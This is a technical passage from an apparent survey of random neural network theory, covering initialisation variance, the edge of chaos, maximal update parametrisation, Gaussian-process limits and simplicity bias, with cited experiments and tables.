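| C_W | Factor per layer | Variance after 20 layers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.00000095 | 0.00098 |
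| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3,325 | 58 |

He and colleagues therefore recommended C_W = 2 with zero biases. They compared this with C_W = 1 on image classifiers. At 22 layers both versions trained, although the one with C_W = 2 began to improve sooner. At 30 layers the version with C_W = 1 made no progress. In a 14-layer network the error rates were nearly equal (33.82% against 33.90%), so C_W = 2 helped deep networks train but made little difference to final accuracy when both versions trained. The rule is still standard. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use it for the random ReLU networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*.

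A variance of one millionth is not by itself a problem for a prior over functions. Doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output, so without biases C_W affects only the overall size of the function. Multiplying the output of the C_W = 1 network by 1,024 gives it exactly the same distribution as the output of the C_W = 2 network.

Biases change this. With C_W = 1 and C_b = 1, the variance settles at 2, because 1 + 2/2 = 2. But the biases cancel in the difference between the outputs at two inputs, so the variance of that difference still roughly halves at every layer. After 20 layers the output is typically about 1.4 in size but varies between inputs by only roughly a thousandth. Keeping the variance stable is therefore not enough, and one has to follow pairs of inputs as well.

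### The variance map and the correlation map

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) did this in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*. Their equations are the kernel recursion, applied to one input and then to two. Write q_ℓ for the variance of the pre-activations in layer ℓ at a given input. Setting x = x' in the recursion gives the variance map

q_(ℓ+1) = C_b + C_W E[σ(√q_ℓ Z)²]

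with Z standard normal. For tanh, repeated application of this map leads to a fixed value q*, whatever the starting variance, often within about four layers.

Now take two inputs, both of which have reached the variance q*, and let c_ℓ be the correlation of their pre-activations. Dividing the recursion by q* gives the correlation map

c_(ℓ+1) = (C_b + C_W E[σ(u)σ(v)]) / q*

where u and v are jointly normal with mean zero, variance q* and correlation c_ℓ. A correlation of 1 always stays at 1, since identical inputs give identical outputs. What matters is whether correlations slightly below 1 move towards 1 or away from it. In simulated tanh networks with 1,000 units per layer, Poole and colleagues found close agreement with both maps. The correlations took about 20 layers to settle, far longer than the variances.

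### Order, chaos and the edge between them

Consider two inputs whose pre-activations u and v in some layer are nearly equal. In the next layer the bias cancels from the difference, and the variance of the difference is

C_W E[(σ(u) − σ(v))²] ≈ C_W E[σ'(u)²] E[(u − v)²]

because σ(u) − σ(v) is approximately σ'(u)(u − v), and u − v is almost independent of u. So each layer multiplies a small squared difference by

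χ = C_W E[σ'(u)²]

where u is normal with mean zero and variance q*. If q* is positive, χ is also the slope of the correlation map at 1.

If χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, and nearby inputs draw together. Provided q* is positive, the correlation between any two inputs tends to 1 with depth, and the random function approaches a random constant. If χ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase. Nearby inputs move apart, and the correlation tends to some value c* below 1. With tanh, c* does not depend on how similar the inputs were initially. The edge of chaos is the set of variances with χ = 1.

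Both phases make poor priors in a deep network. In the ordered phase, the Gaussian process's functions all become constant with depth, so the model cannot learn from any data how the output depends on the input. In the chaotic phase, an observation at one input changes the predictions at all other inputs, however close they are, by the same amount, or not at all if c* = 0. Poole and colleagues were more interested in the complexity that chaos produces. They followed a circle of inputs through tanh networks and found that its curvature grows exponentially with depth in the chaotic phase, so even random deep networks compute very complicated functions.

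For tanh without biases, the calculation for three values of C_W goes as follows:

| C_W | q* | χ | What happens with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | Variance shrinks by at least a fifth per layer |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Variance falls slowly, like 1/(2ℓ) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.10 | Variance is stable, inputs decorrelate |

The slope of tanh is 1 at zero and smaller elsewhere. For C_W below 1, the variance therefore shrinks to zero, the units end up on the linear part of tanh, and χ equals C_W. In this special case the whole function shrinks, but the correlation between two inputs does not tend to 1, because a nearly linear layer without biases hardly changes it.

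At C_W = 1 the network is on the edge, but its output still shrinks with depth, and the variance is about 0.005 after 100 layers. For C_W above 1, tanh limits the growth and the variance settles at a positive value. With C_W = 2, a small squared difference between two inputs grows by 10% per layer, or about sevenfold in 20 layers. Because tanh is an odd function, the correlation map without biases takes 0 to 0, and all pairs of inputs end up uncorrelated unless they are identical or exact opposites.

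### How biases move the edge

A bias makes the signals from different inputs more alike, because it adds the same amount to each. It also raises q*, which pushes more tanh units onto the flat parts of the curve, where σ' is small. Both effects push the network towards the ordered phase, so with biases the weight variance must be larger to reach the edge of chaos.

Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, gives a convenient way to trace the edge. Choose the settled variance q*, let u be normal with that variance, and compute

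C_W = 1/E[σ'(u)²]

C_b = q* − E[σ(u)²]/E[σ'(u)²]

For tanh with q* = 0.57, E[σ'(u)²] = 0.568 and E[σ(u)²] = 0.295, which puts the edge at C_W = 1.76 and C_b = 0.05. Raising C_b to 0.09 moves the edge to C_W = 1.95. The edge starts at C_W = 1 and C_b = 0, where q* is zero. A tanh network with C_W = 1.5 is therefore chaotic without biases and ordered with C_b = 0.05.

For ReLU, σ' is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so χ = C_W/2 at any variance, and χ = 1 requires C_W = 2. Each layer then adds C_b to the variance, which grows without limit unless C_b = 0. The edge is therefore the single point C_W = 2, C_b = 0. This matches the rule of He and colleagues, who had not looked at pairs of inputs.

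### How deep a signal reaches

Away from the edge, the correlation approaches its limit exponentially. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, expressed the speed as a depth scale ξ, such that the distance |c_ℓ − c*| shrinks like exp(−ℓ/ξ). Linearising the correlation map at c* gives

ξ = −1 / ln( C_W E[σ'(u)σ'(v)] )

with u and v of variance q* and correlation c*. In the ordered phase c* = 1, and this reduces to ξ = −1/ln χ. As χ approaches 1, ξ grows without bound.

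For tanh with C_b = 0.05 the formula gives:

| C_W | χ | Depth scale ξ | 6ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 3.6 layers | 22 layers |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 16 layers | 95 layers |
| 1.76 | 1 | infinite | infinite |

The chaotic phase has a finite depth scale too. Without biases and with C_W = 2, it is about 22 layers.

Schoenholz and colleagues derived a matching rule for gradients by assuming that the weights in the backward pass are independent of those in the forward pass. Each layer multiplies the squared gradient by χ, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase. At χ = 0.94, 100 layers reduce the squared gradient to about 0.002 of its original value. The assumption is false because backpropagation uses the same weights, but measurements on networks with 240 layers of 300 units agreed well with the prediction except close to the boundary between the two phases.

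Schoenholz and colleagues then conjectured that a network can be trained only if information about its inputs gets through it. They tested this by training networks with 10 to 300 layers, C_W between 1 and 4, and C_b = 0.05 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The networks learned to fit the training data when their depth was at most about 6ξ. At a depth of 6ξ, the difference from c* has shrunk to e^(−6), or about 1/400, of its original size. The same limit fitted the results for both data sets, two training algorithms, and training runs of 200 to 14,000 steps. The researchers read the factor 6 off their plots and had no explanation for it.

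In the ordered phase, correlations are lost and gradients vanish on the same depth scale, so those experiments could not show which one makes training fail. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero during training, separates the two effects. Two copies of one input pass through different random subsets of units and come out different, so a correlation of 1 is no longer a fixed point and ξ stays finite everywhere. The size of the gradient can still be stable. Switching off 1% of the units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, and ξ predicted the trainable region well. This is fairly strong evidence that the correlations matter independently of gradient size.

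### How fast inputs merge on the edge

Although the depth scale is infinite on the edge of chaos, correlations still tend to 1 there, more slowly than exponentially and at a rate that depends on the activation function. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) derived these rates in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*.

Let ε = 1 − c. For a smooth activation function such as tanh, expanding the correlation map near c = 1 gives

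ε_(ℓ+1) ≈ ε_ℓ − ε_ℓ²/β, with β = 2E[σ'(u)²] / (q* E[σ''(u)²])

The solution is roughly ε_0/(1 + ε_0 ℓ/β), which at great depth becomes β/ℓ. For ReLU the kink at zero changes the power:

ε_(ℓ+1) ≈ ε_ℓ − (2√2/(3π)) ε_ℓ^(3/2)

and ε falls like 9π²/(2ℓ²), which is much faster. Take two inputs with correlation 0.5 and pass them through 100 layers. In a ReLU network ε ends up near 0.003. In a tanh network with a bias standard deviation of 0.05, for which Hayou and colleagues put β at about 50, it is still around 0.25.

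They trained networks with 200 layers of 300 units on MNIST for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). An ordered initialisation with C_W = C_b = 1 left accuracy at about 10%, no better than guessing. With initialisation on the edge of chaos, tanh reached 97.2% and ReLU 93.6%. The gap was much wider after ten epochs, when tanh was at 89.8% and ReLU at 66.8%. The theory predicts this ranking, although tanh and ReLU differ in more than their smoothness.

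### Which point on the edge

For ReLU, the edge is a single point, so there is nothing to choose. For tanh, a smaller C_b along the edge means a smaller q* and a larger β, so inputs stay distinct through more layers. But as C_b goes to zero, the network becomes nearly linear and its output vanishes. Hayou and colleagues suggested choosing C_b so that β is about equal to the number of layers. For 30 layers, this gives a bias standard deviation of 0.071, while 0.080 performed best in a search over training runs. For 200 layers, the rule gives 0.022, and the best value in the search was 0.020.

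Caesar arrived at a similar rule with a different method. He sent 128 pairs of inputs through random tanh networks and estimated how much information about the initial similarity of a pair survived. The amount stayed constant along the edge until the depth reached about 2β, and then fell. That is twice the depth Hayou and colleagues would use, which is close given how different the two criteria are. Neither derives the constant from theory. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) also reports that points on the tanh edge are not equally good, because if both variances are too large, the units saturate and learning slows down even though χ = 1.

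Caesar also compared the usual rules for tanh on MNIST, with 100 networks of width 64 per rule, two epochs of training, and no further aids to stability. The mean test accuracies were:

| Initialisation | 32 layers | 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| C_W = 1/3 (PyTorch's setting) | 11% | 11% |
| C_W = 1 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| C_W = 2 | 93.9% | 56.7% |
| On the edge, with C_b matched to the depth | 95.1% | 89.3% |

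Glorot and Bengio had argued against the value 1/3 in 2010. The other choices differ little at 32 layers but a great deal at 96. Part of the gain in the last row comes from a separate change, scaling the first layer so that the signal starts at q* instead of drifting there.

The formula for the edge assumes infinite width. Caesar found that in a typical network of width n, the edge lies at a larger C_W, by about 8/n for tanh with C_b = 0.05. At width 64 and 96 layers, accuracy was 90.3% with a correction for this shift and 89.3% without it, a difference within the statistical error.

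### Outputs that become independent

For some purposes a chaotic network is just what one wants. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for random networks whose outputs at different inputs are almost independent, in order to study whether rare behaviour in a network always has a short explanation. They scaled all inputs so that the first-layer variance is 1, left out biases, and set C_W = 1/E[σ(Z)²] in later layers, which keeps the variance at 1. For nonlinear activation functions, and inputs that are not multiples of one another, they showed that the correlations decay to zero exponentially with depth exactly when

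E[σ(Z)] = 0

The proof expands σ in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with each other when their argument is standard normal. The correlation map then becomes a power series

c_(ℓ+1) = w_0 + w_1 c_ℓ + w_2 c_ℓ² + …

whose coefficients are nonnegative and sum to 1. The constant term w_0 is proportional to the square of E[σ(Z)], so zero is a fixed point only if that mean is zero. Nonlinearity puts some weight on the higher powers, which shrink a correlation between −1 and 1. The slope at 1 is w_1 + 2w_2 + 3w_3 + …, which exceeds 1 if w_0 = 0, so all these networks are chaotic.

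This result covers tanh but not ReLU, whose mean is 1/√(2π). Subtracting that mean from ReLU makes the correlation fall with depth instead of rise. Starting from a correlation of 0.5, ReLU gives 0.61 and 0.68 in the next two layers, while the shifted version gives 0.43 and 0.36. The shifted version needs C_W = 2.93 to keep the variance at 1, which raises χ from 1 to 1.47. The result concerns the limiting kernel. Dunbar and Aaronson expect that, for most activation functions, the width of a finite network must grow exponentially with depth for it to be as close to independence as the kernel implies.

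### What the maps leave out

The maps describe a network before its first training step. They predict quite well whether a deep, plain, fully connected network will start to learn, but much less about what it learns. Glorot and Bengio saw that under the old recipe, gradients at initialisation were smaller in layers nearer the input, but that this pattern reversed very soon after training began. By then the weights depend on the data and on each other, so the variance calculations no longer apply. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) cites studies in which starting on the edge did not by itself lead to good performance on new data.

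Even on the edge, a deep tanh network with biases loses information about the length of its input vector, because the variance at each input settles at q* within a few layers. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) stresses this loss. Most deep networks in practice also have normalisation layers, which rescale the signal, or skip connections, which carry it around a layer. Caesar notes that ReLU networks rely on these and that his tests left them out. According to Huang and Deng, theorists have shifted their attention from signals at initialisation to how hidden units change during training.

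### Maximal update parametrisation

That shift also changed the advice on initial weights. With the usual scaling, the outputs of the hidden units in a very wide network barely change during training. In a network with one hidden layer of width n, for example, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the output of hidden unit j by an amount proportional to η v_j, where v_j is its output weight. As a result, the network's output changes by roughly η times the sum of the v_j².

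If the output weights have variance 1/n, the sum of their squares is about 1. The learning rate must then stay bounded as the network widens, or the output would explode, so each hidden unit changes by only about 1/√n. If the output weights have variance 1/n² instead, the sum is about 1/n. The hidden weights can then have a learning rate proportional to n, and each hidden unit changes by an amount that does not shrink with width.

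Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, applies this idea to networks of any depth. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) uses a version in which all weights are standard normal and each weighted sum is divided by the square root of the number of incoming connections, except at the output, where it is divided by the number itself. The learning rates must scale with width to match. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* proves that μP is the only stable scaling of its kind in which every layer's updates, and the initial output weights, are as large as stability allows.

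At initialisation, the hidden layers of a μP network are the same as those above, so the variance and correlation maps apply to them. But the output weights have variance C_W/n², which makes the output variance shrink like 1/n, so without an output bias the untrained network becomes the zero function in the infinite-width limit. These small weights do not affect how signals pass through the hidden layers, as *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) explains. This scaling would, however, be useless as a Bayesian prior at infinite width, because it puts all the probability on a single function and no data could change that.

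μP is useful in practice because the best learning rate hardly depends on width. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) used this to tune learning rates on small models and reuse them on large ones, including language models. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), researchers have tested the method on transformers, the usual architecture for language models, with up to 10 billion parameters. However, *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites findings that the benefit appears mainly early in training, and that longer runs also need an adjusted weight decay, a term that pulls the weights towards zero. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that learning rates transfer across widths in deep linear networks, but there is still no general proof for networks with nonlinear activation functions.

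## 2018 onward: Bayesian prediction and the study of untrained networks

The Gaussian limit for deep networks allows prediction with an infinitely wide network without storing or training any weights. It also gives the probability distribution over the functions an untrained network can compute.

### Regression with the network kernel

Williams's prediction formulas for one hidden layer also apply to deep networks, with the deep network's kernel K replacing his. At a new input x_*, the mean is k_*ᵀ (K_m + τ²I)⁻¹ t and the variance is K(x_*, x_*) − k_*ᵀ (K_m + τ²I)⁻¹ k_*. Here t is the vector of training targets, τ² is the noise variance, K_m contains the kernel values between training inputs, and k_* contains those between x_* and the training inputs.

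Consider a ReLU network with two input coordinates, one hidden layer, C_W = 2 and no biases. For inputs of length 1 at an angle θ to each other, the kernel is (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π. Let the training targets be 1 at the input (1, 0) and −1 at (0, 1), and let the new input have length 1 and lie 30° from the first and 60° from the second. The kernel values between the new input and the two training inputs are 0.881 and 0.609, and the kernel value between the training inputs is 0.318.

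| Data | Mean at the new input | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| First target only, no noise | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Both targets, no noise | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Both targets, noise variance 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.17 |

At (−1, 0), far from both training inputs, two noiseless targets give a mean of −0.47 and a variance of 0.89, so the prediction remains very uncertain. The variance formula does not contain the targets t, so targets of 1,000 and −1,000 would give the same variances.

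### Against trained networks

Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, applied these formulas to MNIST and CIFAR-10 with up to 50,000 training images. That is fifty times the practical limit Neal gave in 1998 and requires 125,000 times as much computation. They treated classification as regression, with one output per class and targets of 0.9 for the correct class and −0.1 for the others. The kernel for tanh has no closed formula, so they scaled all image vectors to the same length, computed the two-dimensional integral once on a grid of variances and correlations, and interpolated between the grid values at every layer.

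Their opponents were fully connected networks, trained on the same targets with a variant of stochastic gradient descent and without dropout. Lee and colleagues used validation data to choose the depth and variances of both models, as well as the width and learning rate of the networks. The test accuracies were:

| Training images | ReLU network | ReLU Gaussian process | tanh network | tanh Gaussian process |
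|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 | 92.52% | 92.79% | 92.54% | 92.66% |
| MNIST, 50,000 | 98.64% | 98.75% | 98.57% | 98.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 32.25% | 36.08% | 33.78% | 37.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 45,000 | 53.13% | 55.66% | 50.34% | 55.58% |

Including the runs with 10,000 images, the Gaussian process did better in 11 of 12 comparisons. The margins are tiny on MNIST and larger on CIFAR-10. Neither model classified CIFAR-10 well, since both got more than four in ten photographs wrong.

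The accuracy of the trained networks approached that of the Gaussian process as they got wider. The Gaussian process did best with weight and bias variances near the edge of chaos, where deep networks are easiest to train. It also gave a usable measure of its own uncertainty. When Lee and colleagues sorted the test images by predicted error and averaged over groups of 100, groups with a larger predicted error had a larger actual error.

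### Against finite Bayesian networks

Gradient descent does not compute a Bayesian posterior, so a gap between a trained network and the Gaussian process could come from the width or from the training method. Matthews and colleagues removed the second possibility by using Bayesian inference for both models. Their finite network had three hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, and they sampled its posterior with long runs of Markov chain Monte Carlo. This is so slow that they had to use small data sets:

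| Data set | Training points | Input dimension | Agreement with the Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple regression | 3 | 1 | Very close |
| Exclusive-or function | 4 | 2 | Very close; posterior means differ by 0.064 on average |
| Targets from a random network | 10 | 4 | Close; the network is slightly more certain |
| Snelson, a standard regression test | 100 | 1 | Very close |
| Smoothed exclusive-or function | 100 | 2 | Close |
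| Yacht hulls | 100 | 6 | Poor |

The yacht task is to predict a hull's resistance in water from six measurements. On 208 test hulls, the finite network assigned clearly higher probability to the true values than the Gaussian process did. Matthews and colleagues tuned the prior variances for the Gaussian process and then used them for both models, so the tuning does not explain the network's advantage. The yacht data also have the most input dimensions of the six datasets, so the close agreement on the other five may not carry over to larger problems.

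On the Snelson data, the Markov chain took 44 hours on ten processor cores to draw two million samples. The Gaussian process took seconds. Matthews and colleagues concluded that some published experiments with Bayesian networks would probably have given much the same results with a Gaussian process, and recommended routinely comparing the two.

### From the prior to the posterior

The limit theorems concern the prior, and a prior can converge to a Gaussian process without its posterior converging to that process's posterior. Suppose a random function is a draw from a Gaussian process with variance 1 at every input, except that with probability 1/n it is a fixed function with f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 10. As n grows, the probability of the fixed function goes to zero and the prior converges to the Gaussian process. Suppose we then observe that f(0) is exactly 1. A draw from the Gaussian process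 has probability zero of taking this exact value, so the function must be the fixed one, and the posterior puts f(1) at 10 for every n.

Measurement noise removes the problem. If the observation has noise with standard deviation 0.1, many ordinary functions could have produced it, and the posterior probability of the atypical function falls from 65% at n = 10 to 1.6% at n = 1,000.

Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, proved that the posterior converges whenever the prior does, under a condition on the likelihood ℓ(f), the probability (or density) of the observed targets given the function f. It must be continuous and bounded, must depend on the network only through its outputs at the training inputs, and must be the same function at every width. The data must also have a positive average likelihood under the limiting prior.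 Normal noise meets the condition, as do the usual class probabilities in classification. Exact observations do not. To see why the condition is enough, write the posterior expectation of any bounded continuous quantity h(f) as

E[h(f) | data] = E[h(f) ℓ(f)] / E[ℓ(f)]

Both expectations on the right are of bounded continuous functions under the prior, so they converge when the prior converges in distribution.

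Convergence of the posterior mean requires an extra condition because f(x) is not bounded. A function with f(1) = n² could become less and less probable as n grows and still drive the posterior mean of f(1) to infinity. Hron and colleagues therefore also require the corresponding expectations under the prior to converge. With a classification likelihood, the limiting posterior is not Gaussian, although the limiting prior is.

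They checked the theorem by rejection sampling, which draws a network from the prior and keeps it with a probability proportional to its likelihood. This samples the exact posterior but discards nearly every draw. On a very small data set, 8,596 of two million draws were kept for networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 error-function units. As the width rose from 1 to 1,000, the posterior means and variances moved towards those of the Gaussian process, and at 1,000 the two were indistinguishable in plots.

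In a wide network, data can change the posterior over functions substantially while barely changing the posterior of any individual weight. If the hidden layer of n units is held fixed and one target is observed at the input x, the mean of each output weight v_j shifts by an amount proportional to h_j(x)/n. At n = 10,000, this shift is typically around 0.0001, while the weight's prior standard deviation is about 0.01. Together, the 10,000 shifts still change the output substantially. Hron and colleagues prove that as the width goes to infinity, the posterior of each individual weight becomes the same as its prior, and only the output bias changes.

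The theorem of Hron and colleagues covers only the exact posterior. A common approximation to it, called mean-field, treats all the weights as independent. But each output weight v_j has to shift in the direction of its own unit's output h_j(x), which depends on the random hidden weights, and independent weights cannot capture that dependence. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2022) proves, under certain assumptions, that the predictions of this approximation converge to the prior Gaussian process as the width grows.

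### A kernel that learns no features

The main objection to the Gaussian process as a model of neural networks is that its kernel is fixed before any data arrive. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the functions K(x, x_i), one for each training input x_i, and the targets affect only the coefficients in that sum. Suppose the target depends on just the first of 100 input coordinates. The kernel of a network with normally distributed weights depends on the inputs only through their lengths and dot products, so it gives all 100 coordinates equal importance whatever the targets are. A finite network can strengthen its connections to the first coordinate and weaken the others. Matthews and colleagues recall that David MacKay raised the objection in 2002 for networks with one hidden layer, as Neal had before him. They consider it more serious for deep networks, since many researchers attribute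 the success of deep learning to learned hierarchies of features.

Lee and colleagues replied that learning features brought no noticeable advantage in their experiments. Those experiments are good evidence about fully connected networks on the two image sets, but they provide little evidence about architectures that exploit the structure of images. The yacht data, however, suggest that learning features can help.

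Another reply is that the kernel adapts if one learns C_W and C_b from the data, but Matthews and colleagues doubt that so few numbers can replace a learned representation. In the example with 100 coordinates, no choice of the two variances would single out the first coordinate. One can also train an ordinary network to produce features and put a Gaussian process on top, but the features come from the trained network rather than from the infinite-width prior. The remaining option is to avoid the Gaussian limit, for example with narrow layers, infinite variance or dependent weights, but this gives up the simple formulas.

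### Where gradient descent starts

In the theory of the neural tangent kernel, training starts from a draw f_0 of this same Gaussian process. A second kernel, Θ(x, x'), determines how the function then changes. It sums, over all the parameters, the derivative of the output at x times the derivative at x', and in the infinite-width limit it stays constant during training. If gradient descent reduces the squared error to zero, the final function is

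f_0(x_*) + Θ_*ᵀ Θ_m⁻¹ (t − f_0(X))

where f_0(X) lists the initial outputs at the training inputs, and Θ_* and Θ_m are the counterparts of k_* and K_m. Since f_0 has mean zero, averaging over initialisations leaves Θ_*ᵀ Θ_m⁻¹ t, which is the Bayesian mean for a different kernel, as *The role of a layer in deep neural networks* (2019) notes. In the experiment by Hron and colleagues, the predictions from Θ differed visibly from the true Bayesian posterior.

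### A bias towards simple functions

A random network can be studied without training data by asking which functions it tends to compute. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) examines networks with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and an output rounded to 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. If all were equally likely, no function would in practice appear twice. In samples of up to ten billion random networks, some functions appeared many times, and these functions were simple.

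To measure simplicity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones and computed its Lempel–Ziv complexity, roughly the number of new patterns one meets when reading the string from left to right. The probability of a function f with complexity C(f) stayed below a bound of the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aC(f) + b)

with constants a and b that do not depend on f. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(r ln 2^128), which is 0.011 for the most common. Extended to all 2^128 functions, this formula spans 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, because ten billion samples cannot measure probabilities much below one in ten billion.

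The Gaussian limit explains part of the bias. If the outputs at two inputs are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation ρ, they have the same sign with probability

1/2 + (arcsin ρ)/π

In a ReLU network without biases, the probability that two orthogonal inputs get the same label is 0.60 with one hidden layer and 0.71 with three. Functions that give most inputs the same label are therefore much more common than they would be if each label were an independent coin toss. Valle Pérez and colleagues also tested the Gaussian process limit on labellings of ten MNIST images. Networks with two hidden layers of 784 units produced each labelling about as often as the Gaussian process did.

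Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved that this bias exists even without hidden layers. Their result concerns a single unit with n binary inputs and no bias term, which outputs 1 if its weighted sum is positive. If the weight distribution is symmetric, so that every combination of signs is equally likely, the number of input patterns labelled 1 is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to 2^n − 1. With two inputs and weights of sizes a > b, the sign combinations ++, +−, −+ and −− label 3, 2, 1 and 0 patterns as 1. With seven inputs, the function that is 0 everywhere has probability 1/128, compared with 1/2^128 if all functions were equally likely. Mingard and colleagues also proved that, in the infinite-width limit, each added ReLU layer strengthens the bias towards unequal numbers of zeros and ones.

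In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested whether this bias helps trained networks generalise. They weakened the bias in ten-layer tanh networks by raising the weights' standard deviation from 1 to 8, which makes the networks chaotic. They then trained the networks to fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly and tested them on the rest. The networks with large initial weights made many more errors on simple target functions, but both kinds did badly on very complex ones. In ReLU networks the same change barely affects the prior, which makes sense because without biases, rescaling the weights of a ReLU network never changes the sign of its output.

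Even at a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times more likely than the average function. But the number of functions with complexity C grows roughly like 2^C. At a standard deviation of 1, the probability of a single function falls at about the same rate as complexity increases, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. At 8, the probability falls more slowly, so a random network is much more likely to compute a complex function than a simple one.

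These experiments support the idea that the prior matters after training, but a general explanation also needs gradient descent to find each fitting function about as often as random draws would. Valle Pérez and colleagues found close agreement, with some scatter, for the small Boolean network. They then used the Gaussian process to estimate the probability P that a random network labels all m training examples correctly. If training does behave like random drawing, the expected error ε on new examples satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

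−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P) + ln(2m/δ))/(m − 1)

For fully connected networks trained on 10,000 MNIST images in two classes, the bound on the error was 16.9% and the actual error was 3.1%. That bound corresponds to a P of about e^(−1,800), which is tiny but far larger than e^(−6,931), the probability of guessing all 10,000 labels correctly by tossing a coin. On CIFAR-10, the bound was 51.8%, no better than guessing, while the actual error was 34.1%.

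### Random draws that fit the data

Instead of using gradient descent, one can draw random networks until one of them fits the training data. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, call this "Guess & Check" and report that earlier experiments disagreed on whether it generalises as well as gradient descent. They studied the recovery of an unknown low-rank matrix from a few linear measurements, a problem simple enough for proofs. The model is a product of random weight matrices with an activation function between them. Each column of the resulting matrix is the output of a fully connected network without biases when one input coordinate is 1 and the rest are 0.

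These inputs are orthogonal, so their first-layer pre-activations are uncorrelated. If σ is an odd function, such as tanh, E[σ(u)σ(v)] is zero for uncorrelated normal u and v, so the kernel between different inputs stays zero at every layer. Different outputs are also independent in the limit. Hanin's theorem, which does not require normal weights, therefore implies that the entries of the matrix become independent normal variables as the width grows. Alexander and colleagues test the matrix on measurements orthogonal to the training measurements. For a matrix with independent normal entries of equal variance, the two sets of measurements are independent, so draws that fit the training data to within a fixed error generalise no better than draws made without regard to that data. With normal weights, the difference between the two success probabilities shrinks at least as fast as one over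 the square root of the width.

Gradient descent from small initial weights provably succeeds on a version of this problem with a linear activation function and two weight matrices. Increasing depth has the opposite effect to increasing width. When the activation function is linear, the product of the weight matrices is suitably normalised and the unknown matrix has rank one, the random draws generalise almost perfectly at great depth, because a product of many random matrices is close to rank one.

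The result is compatible with the simplicity bias of the Boolean networks. Guess & Check fails here because the limiting kernel is zero between different inputs, so an observation at one input carries no information about another. Boolean inputs, by contrast, often overlap, and ReLU gives even orthogonal inputs a positive correlation. However, Guess & Check also got worse with width in experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and a variant of ReLU, a case the theorem does not cover.

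### One network, many inputs

In all these results, the inputs are fixed and the average is taken over random weights. Wu and colleagues instead take one random network with known weights and estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs. The Gaussian limit does not give this average, because it describes the whole population of networks, across which the average is random with mean zero.

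With one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases, the answer is exact. For a standard normal input X, the pre-activation w_j · X of hidden unit j is normal with standard deviation |w_j|, so its average ReLU output is |w_j|/√(2π). The average output of the network is therefore

(v_1 |w_1| + … + v_n |w_n|)/√(2π)

where v_j is the output weight of unit j. With C_W = 2 this is typically about 0.8 in size in a wide network, even though it averages to zero across networks.

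When the inputs vary, the pre-activations in deeper layers are only approximately normal. Wu and colleagues track their means and covariances from layer to layer, along with higher cumulants, which are zero for a normal distribution and so measure the departure from it. Sampling, which runs many random inputs through the network and averages the outputs, takes time proportional to n²/ε² for width n and a squared error of ε². For polynomial activation functions and sufficiently small ε, Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to only n/ε². In tests on ReLU networks of width 256, it was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked cumulants up to fourth order did worse than sampling.

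The method is especially useful for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a pre-activation exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. The relative error stayed below 30% for events with probabilities near one in 570,000, which that many samples would almost always miss. They hope eventually to train networks to avoid rare but catastrophic behaviour, but their guarantees apply only to random weights. For trained networks, they expect to need a method that separates the structure created by training from the remaining randomness.

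## 2019 to 2022: non-Gaussian weights and the rule for biases

The 2018 theorem of Matthews and colleagues assumes normal weights, but many networks draw their initial weights from other distributions. Some practitioners prefer uniform weights because a normal distribution occasionally produces a very large weight. With one hidden layer, the output weights affect the limit only through their variance. In 2021 Hanin proved a similar result for all the weights of a deep network except those in the first layer.

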